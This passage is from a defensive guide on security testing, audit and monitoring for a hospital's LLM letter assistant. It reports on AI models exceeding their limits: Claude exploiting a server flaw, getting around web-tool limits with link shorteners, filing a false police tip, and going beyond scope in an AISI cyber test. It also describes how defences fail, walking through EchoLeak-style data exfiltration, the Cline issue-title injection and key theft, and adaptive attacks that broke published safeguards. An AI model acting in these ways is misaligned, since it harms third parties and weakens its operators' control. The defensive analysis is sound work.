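This makes the hospital's attacker more dangerous than the threat model describes. The outsider can send a hundred letters over several months but can practise without limit. Anyone can rent the same model, build a rough copy of the assistant and try thousands of letters on it before posting the few that work. The hospital should therefore allow the attacker many more attempts in its tests than the number of letters it expects to receive.

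Transfer also affects which static lists are worth using. A list of attacks that succeeded against a robust model is much more useful than a longer list that succeeded against a weak one. The 2026 competition's public set contains 95 attacks on Qwen, which the organisers released because none of them worked on any closed model. The hospital would therefore learn almost nothing if these attacks failed against a closed model. The organisers run the full benchmark on request, which would be a better test.

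### Twelve published defences

Many papers that propose a safeguard report very few successful attacks against it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 of these safeguards with attacks adapted to each one. They used three kinds of automated search and an online contest with more than 500 people, and chose the attack they thought most likely to work against each safeguard.

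| Type of defence | Defences tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| A separate model that filters text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90%, except PIGuard at 71% |
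| A hidden check that the attacker should not know about | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel failed in every case; MELON 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew how it worked |

Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. Against MetaSecAlign, for example, AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded 96% of the time.

The human participants also did better than the automated search. On a selection of the scenarios, they succeeded every time as a group, while the search succeeded 69% of the time. A hospital therefore shouldn't rely on automated attacks alone, though two hired experts probably won't match several hundred people.

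These results may not fully apply to the hospital. The automated attackers had a lot of computing power, and in the filter tests they could see how confident the filter was about each attempt. Someone posting letters to the hospital could not see this. Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could fail, not how much effort an attacker would need to break it. The study therefore shows that none of the 12 defences is a dependable barrier, but not that they are worthless. The researchers recommend filters for stopping unsophisticated attacks, as one part of a larger defence.

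The hospital could install a filter for that purpose, but when it works out what the outsider in its threat model can achieve, it should assume that the letter gets past the filter.

### The filter that held

One kind of filter has done much better. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine configurations of a chatbot whose system prompt contained three secrets, including an access token. An automated attacker sent ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds.

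Most of the defences still looked fairly strong after 25 rounds, but input screening failed at round 39, written security rules at round 49, and markers around the user's text at round 84. The two strongest prompt-based defences lasted until rounds 247 and 277. In each case, the attacker made little progress for a long time and then obtained nearly everything in a single round. A test that stopped at 25 rounds would have missed all five failures.

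Two configurations leaked nothing in at least 15,000 attacks. Both had an output filter, ordinary code that blocks any response containing text from the system prompt. An attacker can persuade a model to reveal a secret, but persuasion does not work on the filter because it only compares strings.

The result is slightly weaker than it looks because the scoring program, like the output filter, searched for exact text. Both would have missed a secret that the model paraphrased or encoded. Deep and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Their claim that every other defence broke also needs qualifying. When they combined all the defences except the output filter, the worst response in 5,000 attacks scored 0.10. Each complete secret was worth 0.30, so no response revealed one. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing.

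Even a perfect version of this filter would protect only information that the hospital can list in advance, such as an access token, which is a fixed string that the filter can match. The hospital could also run the name-and-number search from its tests on real drafts, but that search would still miss a description of someone that doesn't name them.

Harmful actions are harder to filter because they often look like legitimate ones. A booking that an attacker caused has the same format as one that a doctor requested. Omissions are even harder to catch, because a missing allergy leaves no text for the filter to find.

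### Filters, limits and what they cost

Unlike a filter, a limit such as the restricted lookup tool doesn't need to recognise an attack to work. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs of this kind, which restrict what an agent can do and keep untrusted text from deciding which tools run. Their competition didn't test any such designs, so it didn't measure how much they improve security or reduce usefulness.

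More measurements exist for filters and model training. In *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models*, Onitiju and Vakilinia (2026) built a four-layer filter that detected 83% of attacks on average and wrongly flagged 5% of 400 harmless prompts. At that false alarm rate, the hospital would have to check about 20 extra letters a day by hand. The test used fixed attacks, so an attacker who adapts to the filter would probably get more than 17% of attacks past it.

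Making the model itself more cautious also has a drawback. Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026), in *aiXamine*, ran more than 5,000 tests on over 120 models and found that models with stronger safety training generally refused more harmless requests. They warn that a model can score 99.3 on safety and still refuse one harmless query in three. In a hospital, where many ordinary letters mention overdoses, self-harm or abuse, such a model might refuse the letters that most need an answer.

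Better security does not always make a system much less helpful. Jain and colleagues also held a contest in which teams wrote the software around one fixed model. The attack success rate differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst defences, so the surrounding software had a large effect. The median team's system still gave a helpful first answer to 96.6% of harmless requests. These requests came from different scenarios than the main attacks, so the contest does not show exactly how much each security improvement reduced helpfulness.

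Small changes can help against some attacks but not others. When the researchers added one paragraph telling the model to trust the main task over later additions that contradicted it, the attacks' success rate across six scenarios fell from 41% to 26%. The rate fell to zero in the two scenarios about false authority but did not change in the one about keeping a secret.

The hospital doesn't need to run attacks to estimate how often its limit would block legitimate work. It can count last year's referral letters that needed a second patient's record, such as those about a mother and her newborn baby. If there are only a few, a clerk can authorise the second record by hand.

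### Recent models and results that have expired

Developers publish attack rates in *system cards*, the reports that accompany new models. The table shows figures from 2026.

| Model | Setting | Success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding | 0% over 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a computer through its screen | 17.8% on one attempt, 78.6% within 200 | VentureBeat |
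| Claude Opus 4.6 with safeguards | Operating a computer through its screen | 57.1% within 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 2.09% | Digital Applied (2026) |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| GPT-5.6, three versions | Indirect injection | 2.94% to 3.77% | TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* |
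| GPT-5.6 Sol | Direct injection | About 0.05% | TechRepublic |

The companies designed these tests themselves, so readers cannot use the table to rank Anthropic's models against OpenAI's. Within each company's tests, the results vary widely with the setting and the type of attack. The same Claude model resisted every attack in one setting and failed more than half the time in another, even with safeguards. GPT-5.6 Sol was about 75 times as likely to fail against planted instructions as against direct ones. The hospital mostly faces planted instructions, so a supplier that quotes only its failure rate for direct attacks omits the more important number.

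Newer models seem harder to attack. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result so far on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan. Later versions soon followed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 is dated 1 September, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days later. OpenAI cautioned that seeing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting, and the same applies to security tests. The hospital should read the card for the exact version it rents and look for the setting closest to its own.

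Academic papers can be out of date on the day they appear. Onitiju and Vakilinia tested five models with 2,000 hostile prompts each and found attack success rates from 11.9% to 29.8%. Their paper, published in March 2026, recommends the model with the lowest rate, Llama 2, "for maximum security", although Meta released it in 2023. The other models included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Haiku, which their developers had long since replaced. A hospital that followed the recommendation would get an outdated model because it did well against old attacks. The researchers collected the original prompts from public websites and forums, so newer models may have been trained on them, which would contaminate the results.

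Tests of filters have the same problem. In *Benchmarking Llama Model Security Against OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, Shahin and Alsmadi (2026) gave 100 fixed hostile prompts to five Llama Guard models, which Meta built to classify text as safe or unsafe. The models flagged between 7% and 76% of the prompts. They were from the second and third generations, although a fourth already existed. Another weakness is that every prompt was hostile, so a program that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. A small general-purpose Llama model scored 73%, but the study cannot show whether it recognised the attacks or just answered "unsafe" most of the time.

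### A test plan for the hospital

The hospital can use public competitions to choose a model, so it doesn't need to hold its own. It can spend its budget on testing its tools, letters and doctors, which nobody else will test.

The hospital should test a full copy of the assistant that contains only invented patients and sends its mail to a test mailbox. The supplier's safeguards should be on, as they will be in real use. The hospital also needs the supplier's written permission, because the contract may forbid attacks on the model. Testers then try to get another patient's details out of the system and to make it produce a draft that leaves out a fact from the clinicians' list.

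1. **Test the limits without the model.** An engineer sends requests straight to the lookup tool and the mail system, as an attacker with complete control of the model could. The engineer asks for the wrong records, uses expired tokens and tries addresses outside the directory. Any request that gets through is an ordinary software fault, and the hospital fixes it before going on.
2. **Run a static test.** A few hundred known attacks, preferably ones that have beaten robust models, will find the obvious weaknesses cheaply. The hospital keeps this set to run again after every change.
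3. **Run automated adaptive attacks.** At least three different attacking models should each get several hundred rounds per goal, since some defences in the study by Deep and colleagues lasted more than 200 rounds before they broke. The hospital runs the test once with attackers that see only the replies an outsider would get, and once with attackers that see every draft and tool call. The difference shows how much its security depends on secrecy.
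4. **Bring in a red team.** Two or three specialists work for a week or two with the system prompt, the filter settings and the data-flow diagram in front of them. A clinician joins them, because a security expert may not know which omissions are dangerous. The team also tries routes that the automated test may have missed, such as a hostile letter that a clerk files weeks before it takes effect.
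5. **Switch off one safeguard at a time.** The testers repeat their best attacks and a sample of ordinary letters with each safeguard off in turn. If a filter stops nothing that the other safeguards miss but delays fifty letters a week, the hospital can remove it.
6. **Test the doctor's check.** The hospital measures how many faulty drafts the doctors miss, this time using drafts from successful attacks.
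7. **Measure the finished system.** After the last repair, the hospital freezes the settings and runs 1,500 new letters, modelled on every kind of attack that worked in the earlier steps. These letters provide the figure that it compares with its 0.2% threshold for leaks.

The two goals need different rules for passing. The lookup tool and the address list should make it impossible for another patient's details to reach an attacker, so the assistant fails if this happens even once in step 3 or 4, however low the average rate was. The hospital then fixes the path the leak took and repeats those steps.

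The hospital should expect the testers to succeed in causing omissions, because no permission prevents an omission. If they find a letter that works every time, protection depends entirely on the doctors, who would have to catch at least 99 of every 100 faulty drafts, based on the hospital's earlier figures.

Busy doctors are unlikely to be that reliable. If step 6 confirms this, the hospital should either use ordinary software to copy more of the critical facts into each reply, or limit the assistant to letters about appointments and other administrative matters and have doctors write the clinical replies.

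## Audit, certification and independent testing

The hospital can test its own assistant by attacking it, but it can't look inside the company that supplies the model. Patients, insurers and regulators, in turn, may not accept the hospital's word that the assistant is safe. Both they and the hospital have to rely on checks made by someone else. A supplier may call its product "assessed" after any of four quite different checks.

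| Check | What the assessor examines | Who usually pays | What a pass means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | Whatever evidence the organisation gathers about itself | The organisation | The organisation takes responsibility for its statement that it conforms |
| Second-party review | The supplier's documents and answers, and sometimes its premises | The customer | The customer is willing to accept the remaining risk |
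| Third-party certification | Evidence that a management system, product or service meets a named standard | The organisation that wants the certificate | An outside body found that it conformed, within the scope printed on the certificate |
| Independent security testing | One version of a system, by attacking it | Whoever orders the test | The testers did not reach the agreed goals with the time and access they had |

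Independence is a poor guide to an assessor's method. An outside auditor who only reads documents has no stake in the assistant but won't discover a letter that gets past the model. The hospital's own red team might discover it, but their colleagues built the assistant and want it to pass. In EN 304 223, ETSI says that operators and developers "should" use independent security testers with skills relevant to their AI systems. The standard doesn't require an outsider to check the operator's own system, so the hospital could declare conformity itself.

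For second-party reviews, the AI Standards Hub, a UK initiative, suggests using EN 304 223 as a common baseline for supplier requirements and procurement. The hospital then doesn't have to write its own questionnaire. The supplier still writes the answers, so the hospital should ask for documents that support the important ones.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

An auditor who certifies the hospital against ISO/IEC 42001 examines how it manages AI. The auditor might ask who is responsible for the assistant, read the risk assessment for the lookup tool, and check that somebody reviewed it on time. If the records are in order, the hospital can pass even if the auditor never tests the assistant with a hostile letter.

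Bodies that certify management systems work to ISO/IEC 17021-1, while those that certify products and services work to ISO/IEC 17065. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) write in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* that accreditation to ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not give a body the competence to assess technical systems. An individual auditor may have that competence, but the hospital cannot infer it from the accreditation.

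The certificate also applies to the organisation, which may run dozens of AI applications. If the hospital connected the assistant to its booking system the day after the audit, the certificate would still be valid, even though the connection would create a new attack path.

A certified supplier probably has a procedure for releasing new versions and a named person who deals with vulnerability reports. The hospital should read the certificate's scope first, because it may cover a different service from the one the hospital rents.

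### ETSI's document for assessing systems against EN 304 223

ETSI describes TS 104 216, "Conformance assessment for AI (EN 304 223)", as guidance on evaluating and validating systems against the provisions of EN 304 223. It is a technical specification, which ETSI can approve without the national vote that a European Standard needs. Early in 2026, techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* described the specification as still in development.

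Without agreed criteria, one assessor might accept a written explanation of why the lookup tool needs its permissions, while another might test the tool by sending it requests for the wrong records. A hospital that buys an assessment against EN 304 223 should ask which edition or draft of TS 104 216 the assessor will use. If the assessor will use none, the hospital should ask for the criteria in writing before work begins.

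### Continuous auditing, step by step

ETSI's TS 104 008, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), addresses the problem that an audit result goes out of date when the system changes. In its January announcement of the specification, ETSI (2026) argued that audits at a single point in time are no longer sufficient for systems that developers keep updating and retraining. The specification describes a cycle in which software collects evidence and updates a system's conformity status. It can be used with any set of requirements, not only those for security.

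One of its examples resembles the hospital's assistant. A fictional company, ACME, has an assistant that summarises customers' support tickets and drafts replies, and ACME wants to keep personal data out of its outputs and logs. The cycle has six steps:

1. **Scoping (A0).** ACME collects the requirements that apply, in this case from the GDPR and the AI Act, and combines them into one document. If sources conflict, law comes before harmonised standards, and those come before industry practice and company policy.
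2. **Operationalisation (A1).** ACME turns "no personal data in answers or logs" into something a program can measure, the share of outputs and log entries that contain detected personal data. It sets a limit of 0.5% and schedules a check every week and after each new deployment. The people with an interest in the system review and approve this plan.
3. **Gathering evidence (A2).** A program scans the logs and a sample of outputs for names, email addresses and phone numbers.
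4. **Analysis (A3).** The software compares the measured rate with the limit and records any failure.
5. **Reporting (A4).** ACME's report gives a rate of 0.3%, a pass, and the status "conformant", with a link to the evidence.
6. **Follow-up (A5).** After a failure, the company corrects the problem, and the next round of measurements shows whether the correction worked.

The second step partly fills the gap that EN 304 223 leaves on thresholds. ETSI requires an organisation to justify each pass mark by the system's intended use and to document known sources of measurement error. If the measuring tool contains AI, the organisation must cover that tool's errors too.

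In the example, a system could also pass the audit while remaining easy to attack, because the scan covers real outputs, almost all of which come from ordinary tickets. One successful attack in 10,000 outputs would add only 0.01 percentage points to the rate, a fiftieth of the limit. Missed leaks also lower the measured rate. If the scanner detects 60% of leaks and raises no false alarms, a measured rate of 0.3% means a true rate of 0.5%.

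ACME's metric wouldn't suit the hospital, because a reply about a patient has to name the patient. The hospital would have to search the replies for other patients' details instead. It should also measure separately how the system handles hostile letters, and count any leak as a failure.

A bigger weakness is that the audited organisation largely sets its own exam. It defines the scope, leads the choice of metrics and criteria, and runs the measurements. The specification then allows three paths:

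- In a self-assessment, the organisation also reviews the report and records its own status.
- In a third-party assessment, an outside body receives the report and evidence and judges them independently. Where applicable, it must verify or formally accept the organisation's scope and metrics.
- In certification, an accredited body audits the evidence and may issue or revoke a certificate. ETSI imagines a "living certificate" that the body's software updates from a continuous feed of data.

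The outside body's acceptance of the metrics needs the closest scrutiny, because an assessor who accepts ACME's metric can check the arithmetic perfectly every week and learn nothing about attacks.

### Assessment routes under the EU AI Act

If the assistant became high-risk, EU law would determine who has to assess it. Jacobs and colleagues describe the assessment routes as they stood before the 2026 amendments. A *notified body* is an outside assessor that a national authority has appointed to do these assessments.

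| High-risk system | Route | Notified body |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics, with harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications fully applied | The provider chooses between internal control and outside assessment | Optional |
| Biometrics, without them | Assessment of the quality management system and technical documentation | Generally required |
| Other uses in Annex III, such as hiring and education | Internal control by the provider | None |
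| Products under the first part of Annex I, such as medical devices | The procedure in the product's own law, with the AI Act's requirements added | Usually required |
| Products under the second part of Annex I, such as vehicles | To follow in changes to the product laws | Depends on those changes |

If a hospital's assistant became high-risk through Annex III, the hospital would probably carry out the assessment itself. A substantial modification to a high-risk system requires a new assessment.

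The EU reused the product procedures so that manufacturers wouldn't need two assessments. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this saves effort but gives too little attention to AI-specific risks, because most of the product laws predate the AI Act and weren't written with AI in mind. Some of the procedures examine the product once, with no audit of the provider's quality management system and no later surveillance. That may be enough for a product that stays the same, but an AI system can change after the inspection, and its behaviour can be hard to predict even if it doesn't. The assessor therefore also needs to know how the provider detects and handles problems in use.

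The borrowed rules also affect which products count as high-risk under the AI Act, because only products that need an outside assessment do. The Medical Devices Regulation exempts most custom-made devices from that assessment, including some in its higher risk classes, so the AI Act's high-risk requirements do not apply to AI in those devices. The same reasoning might apply to devices that hospitals make for their own patients, though Jacobs and colleagues do not discuss them.

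The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would have made the quality-system audit mandatory for these products but removed a requirement to examine the AI system's technical documentation. Under product laws that allow assessment by quality assurance alone, a provider could then have passed without anyone testing the AI itself. Jacobs and colleagues want both the audit and the documentation check. The EU adopted the Omnibus in July 2026, so a provider should read the amended Article 43 before choosing an assessment route.

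The criticism comes from staff of the German Accreditation Body, which oversees private assessors and might gain work if the law required more outside assessment. They are more positive about the assessors' competence and conclude that the requirements for assessment bodies are largely adequate. Their strongest argument is that an assessor should examine both the organisation and the system, and this applies equally to the hospital's voluntary checks.

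These routes aren't fully in place yet. The European Union amended the Act because of a heavier compliance burden, which it attributed partly to the late arrival of national conformity assessment frameworks.

### What the supplier can see and the hospital cannot

The hospital can inspect its system prompt, tools, permissions and logs, but not the model's parameters or training data, or the computers that run the model. It also can't confirm from the outside which model answered a request.

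Zhou and colleagues describe a mid-2024 audit of nine companies that served Meta's openly available Llama models. Of the 31 services tested, 11 produced outputs that differed statistically from those of the models Meta had released. The auditors could detect this because they had the original models for comparison. With a closed model, the hospital can compare the service's outputs only with samples it collected earlier. This may reveal a change, but not whether the service ever ran the model in the contract.

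Suppliers' sharing of stored data between customers is also hidden. To save time, a supplier may store the processed opening of one request and reuse it when another request begins the same way. The second answer then arrives faster, so an attacker can time the answers to test guesses about someone else's text. Researchers cited by Zhou and colleagues checked 17 commercial providers in late 2024 and detected such caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache between users. Suppliers may have changed their practice since, but only they can tell the hospital how they separate its letters from other customers' requests.

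A provider that cooperates can give technical proof of which model it is running. Some processors can run a model in a protected area and produce a signed statement, called an *attestation*, of which software is running there. Running models this way on one generation of Nvidia chips slowed most LLM queries by less than 7%. A mathematical proof that the right model produced an answer offers a stronger guarantee, but one such system took up to 15 minutes per proof on models far smaller than today's best. Zhou and colleagues reviewed ten cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider, and all ten need the provider's help to work.

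A supplier could disclose much more without any new technology. ETSI says that developers should document

- the sources of training data
- the model's intended scope, limitations and likely failures
- its guardrails
- how long the developer keeps data
- how often to review the system.

Developers should also help operators evaluate model changes, for example by offering early access and fixed version numbers. Most of these provisions use "should", so a supplier can refuse and still claim to meet the standard's requirements.

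Existing frameworks require little disclosure. In their November 2026 review, Zhou and colleagues gave a framework full credit for a security goal only if it listed concrete threats or requirements. OWASP's LLM list and MITRE ATLAS received full credit for prompt injection and for attacks that run up costs. NIST's Generative AI Profile received full credit for user data and model behaviour, but none for attacks that run up costs. ISO/IEC 42001 mostly received partial credit because it addresses the goals through management controls.

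The hospital's contract already has to cover the gap in service integrity. The frameworks that received partial credit in this area got it mainly for guarding against malicious components. All these ratings reflect the researchers' own reading of the texts.

The hospital's own audit can also use a supplier's status. ETSI proposes a "chain of assurance", where the hospital's software would automatically query the supplier's assessment results. Each company would vouch for its own part. Somebody still has to test the parts together, because a well-tested model and a correctly built lookup tool can leak a record if the model selects the wrong patient.

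### Outside audits of large developers

According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. The audits start in 2028.

Under a voluntary arrangement that starts sooner, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Reuters (2026) reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The deadline implements the White House accord of September 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

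These audits could give the hospital better evidence about its supplier, particularly if the companies publish the findings. They can't certify the assistant, because the auditors will examine the developer and won't see the hospital's tools, letters or doctors. Two hospitals could rent the same audited model, one with a lookup tool limited to a single record and the other with a tool that can open every patient's record. The audit report would be the same for both, but a successful attack on the second hospital's assistant could expose every record.

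### Whether certificates reward paperwork

A small hospital has neither the access nor the staff to audit a large AI company, but a certifier can do it once on behalf of thousands of customers. The supplier then goes through one demanding audit instead of answering thousands of questionnaires. Certification also helps security staff argue for money and time, since managers who ignored a missing risk assessment may act when it could lose the company a certificate that customers ask for. An outside auditor may also notice problems that staff have grown used to.

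Critics point out that the organisation under assessment usually chooses and pays the certifier, which therefore has a commercial reason not to be known as the strictest. Documents are also easier to audit than resistance to attack, so an organisation with a limited budget may spend it on policies and meeting minutes while the lookup tool keeps its excessive permissions. Buyers can make this worse by ending their own checks once they see a certificate. Jacobs and colleagues warn that even the legally required CE mark, which shows that a product may be sold in the EU, does not protect a provider from product liability.

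The critics are right about the assistant itself, because a week of skilled attacks would reveal more about it than a management audit. Their argument is weaker for the supplier's internal practices, which the hospital can't test by attacking them. Without a certificate, the hospital would usually have only the supplier's own description of those practices. It should therefore accept certificates as evidence about the supplier's organisation and spend its own money on testing the assistant.

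### The evidence to demand

From the model's supplier, the hospital should ask for

- any certificate, with its full scope, expiry date and the name of the accredited body
- security test results for the exact model version, including the success rate of planted instructions, the number of attempts and the safeguards that were on
- the documentation of training data, limitations and likely failures that ETSI recommends
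- a written account of who can read the hospital's letters, how long the supplier keeps them, and whether customers share a cache
- a fixed version number, notice of changes and early access to new versions
- an attestation of the running software, if the supplier offers one
- the findings of any outside audit, or at least a summary that includes the failures.

From its own team and the company that builds or tests the assistant, it should ask for

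- the threat model, the data-flow diagram and a list of every permission the assistant has
- the results of direct tests on the lookup tool and the mail system
- the independent testers' full report, with their goals, access, number of attempts, successful attacks and the result of retesting each repair
- the thresholds, with proof that the hospital set them before the tests
- the log of changes to the system prompt and settings since the last test.

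Each document should name the version it describes, because even a good tester's findings about one version of a model may not hold for a later one.

The supplier may refuse some of these requests, especially from a single hospital. ETSI allows an operator to use a poorly documented model, but the operator must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk, add controls to reduce it, and share that documentation with its users. The hospital's doctors would then know, before relying on the model's drafts, which questions the supplier had declined to answer.

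## Monitoring, incidents and repeat testing

Suppose the assistant passes its final test in March and the hospital starts using it on real letters. In May the supplier replaces the model. In June a department adds a line to the system prompt asking for shorter replies, and the drafts begin to lose detail. By July, attackers have found a kind of letter that nobody had thought of in March. The test result is still accurate for the system tested in March, but the hospital no longer uses that system.

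Attack methods can change within weeks. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July. One team did so by poisoning an agent's memory.

### Changes that should trigger a new test

Principle 11 of EN 304 223 covers updates. Developers must provide security patches where possible and tell operators about them, and operators must pass them on to users. ETSI also recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and test its security again. Principle 12, on monitoring, requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs and watch for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour.

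The standard doesn't define "major update", and changing one line in a system prompt can matter more than changing the model version. The hospital should therefore decide in advance which changes require a new test.

| Change | Related provision | What the hospital repeats |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier changes the model | 5.4.1-2, on major updates | Static test, adaptive attacks and a final measurement with new letters |
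| A patch to the text-extraction software or another component | 5.4.1-1, on patches | Direct tests of the limits, then the static test |
| A new system prompt, filter or setting | 5.1.3-1.1, on changed settings | Static test, ordinary letters, and adaptive attacks on whatever the change could affect |
| A new tool, wider permissions or a new source of text | 5.1.3-1.1 and 5.1.2-6, on permissions | The threat model first, then the whole test plan |
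| An unexplained change in behaviour | 5.4.2-4, on monitoring performance | Static test at once, then an investigation |
| A newly published attack on a similar system | 5.1.3-1, on reviewing threats | The new attack and variations on it |
| An incident or near miss | 5.4.2-1, on logs for investigation and repair | The attack that worked, variations on it, then new letters |

Testing after every small edit would be expensive, so the hospital could collect prompt changes and release them once a month. It can release an urgent patch after the static test and run the slower tests afterward.

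To catch model changes the supplier has not announced, the hospital can run the same 100 ordinary letters through a test copy every week. If 95 usually get a usable draft, chance typically moves the score by no more than about two letters. A score of 93 could therefore easily be due to chance, while 88 is low enough to investigate.

### NIST's mathematical proof

NIST bases its case for this kind of repeated work on a proof by Apostol Vassilev, one of its senior scientists. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) asks whether any fixed set of safeguards can block every prompt that an organisation's policy forbids. To answer this, Vassilev adapts a version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem.

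1. Every safeguard is a computation. Vassilev models safeguards as a *checker*, a program that accepts a statement only if it can verify a proof of it. At first, prompts can have any length and computing power is unlimited.
2. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, because anyone can make one longer by adding harmless text, such as a question about the weather and a request to ignore it.
3. Take the statement "every program that outputs this prompt is longer than $n$ bits". Only finitely many programs have $n$ bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. The statement is therefore true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.
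4. Suppose the checker could verify the statement for one of them. Somebody could then write a program that searches through prompts and proofs until the checker accepts one, and outputs that prompt. The program's length would be about $c + \log_2 n$ bits, where $c$ is a constant. If $n$ is a million and $c$ is 10,000, that comes to about 10,020 bits.
5. This short program would output a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can output, which is a contradiction. So for large $n$ the checker can never verify the statement, even where it is true.

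Vassilev concludes that "there are adversarial prompts that will evade any policy". NIST likewise announced in June 2026 that no finite set of guardrails is universally robust.

That last step is weak because the statement that the checker cannot verify is about program length, and a filter can block a prompt without knowing the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A filter that blocks every prompt is also finite, and nothing gets past it. To rule out such a filter, a proof would have to assume that the system must also accept harmless prompts, and the 2025 version of the argument never uses that assumption.

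Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which accept only a limited amount of text and so could in principle be tested on every possible input. But a model that takes a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ possible inputs of that length, and Vassilev points out that the Earth does not have the resources to test them all.

NIST draws a three-part policy from the proof: red teams keep looking for new attacks, developers update safeguards as the teams find them, and preparations are made to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The proof gives attackers no method for finding a prompt that works, so defenders have a chance to find it first. An attack that worked last month may also fail once the safeguards are updated. NIST wants to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford. In the hospital's earlier formula, an attacker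 pays $c/p$ per success, where $c$ is now the cost of one attempt, and each repair should lower $p$.

Whether it does so by enough is an empirical question. Vassilev writes only that updating the rules "may be effective". Even if every set of safeguards has a gap, that gap might let through one letter in ten or one in a trillion, and the harm might be trivial or fatal. The hospital therefore can't use the proof to choose between testing monthly and yearly. The policy is sensible, but the 12 published defences that Nasr and colleagues broke are better evidence for it than the proof.

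### Two attacks on connected systems

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a person's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes a flaw that let an outsider take data from Copilot by sending one email. When the user later asked about something else, Copilot could retrieve that email along with internal documents. Text the attacker had planted in the email then made Copilot put confidential data into the web address of an image. The user's software loaded the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker without the user clicking anything.

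Several controls failed in turn. A classifier for prompt injection missed instructions that read like a note to a colleague. A filter removed outside links except those written in one particular way. The list of permitted web addresses included a Microsoft service that would fetch pages from elsewhere. The hospital's address list would have a similar weakness if any address on it forwarded mail automatically.

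Aim Security reported the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended variant of an attack already seen "in a dozen different products".

The second case did end in a compromise. Cline, which makes a coding agent, used Claude to sort problem reports on its public GitHub page. Anyone could file a report, and Claude could run commands on the computer that processed it. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) explains how an attacker could plant instructions in a report's title, then tamper with temporary files that the sorting process shared with the process that published new versions. That gave access to the publishing keys.

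A researcher reported the weakness on 1 January 2026, but Cline did nothing until the researcher made it public 39 days later. Cline then removed the process within 30 minutes and replaced its keys, but it deleted the wrong key for npm, a service that distributes software. On 17 February somebody used the key that should have been deleted to publish an altered version of Cline's command-line tool, which also installed the agent OpenClaw without users' consent. The altered version stayed up for about eight hours. Cline found no malicious code and no theft of user data.

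Broad tool access and the shared files made the attack possible, and the unanswered report and botched key replacement gave the attacker time to carry it out. Only the tool access and shared files were failures specific to an AI system's design, and testing the model alone would not have found either of them.

### Errors without an attacker

Models connected to real systems can also do harm when nobody attacks them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting a sensitive form, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using link shorteners to get around limits on its web tool. US government agencies ran some of the sites involved. Anthropic notified each agency and judged the real-world impact minimal.

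Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form asking for information about an unsolved murder, and the model submitted a made-up sighting. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to submit anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The tip was marked as spam, and nobody investigated it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates the tip to 18 July and its discovery in Anthropic's logs to 28 September, 72 days later.

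The failed control was a written instruction. Software that blocked form submissions would have prevented the tip however the model interpreted its instructions. Slow log review then delayed the warning to the police, who called the delay unacceptable.

A more serious incident occurred when the UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 on a simulated network with real internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs (21%), affecting real people and organisations. The testers had switched off the safeguards that Anthropic uses on generally released models, so this rate does not apply to ordinary use.

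An operator needs to distinguish such errors from attacks because they require different fixes. Blocking a sender may stop an attacker, but it doesn't stop a model from taking a harmful step during an ordinary task. Limiting what the tools can do helps with both.

### What to log and who reads it

The hospital should be able to reconstruct what happened to any letter. For each one, it should log

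- the sender, the time of arrival and the extracted text
- the versions of the model, system prompt and filters
- every tool call, including refused ones, with the record numbers involved
- the draft, the doctor's changes and the time the doctor spent on it
- the reply as sent, and its address
- any warnings from the safeguards.

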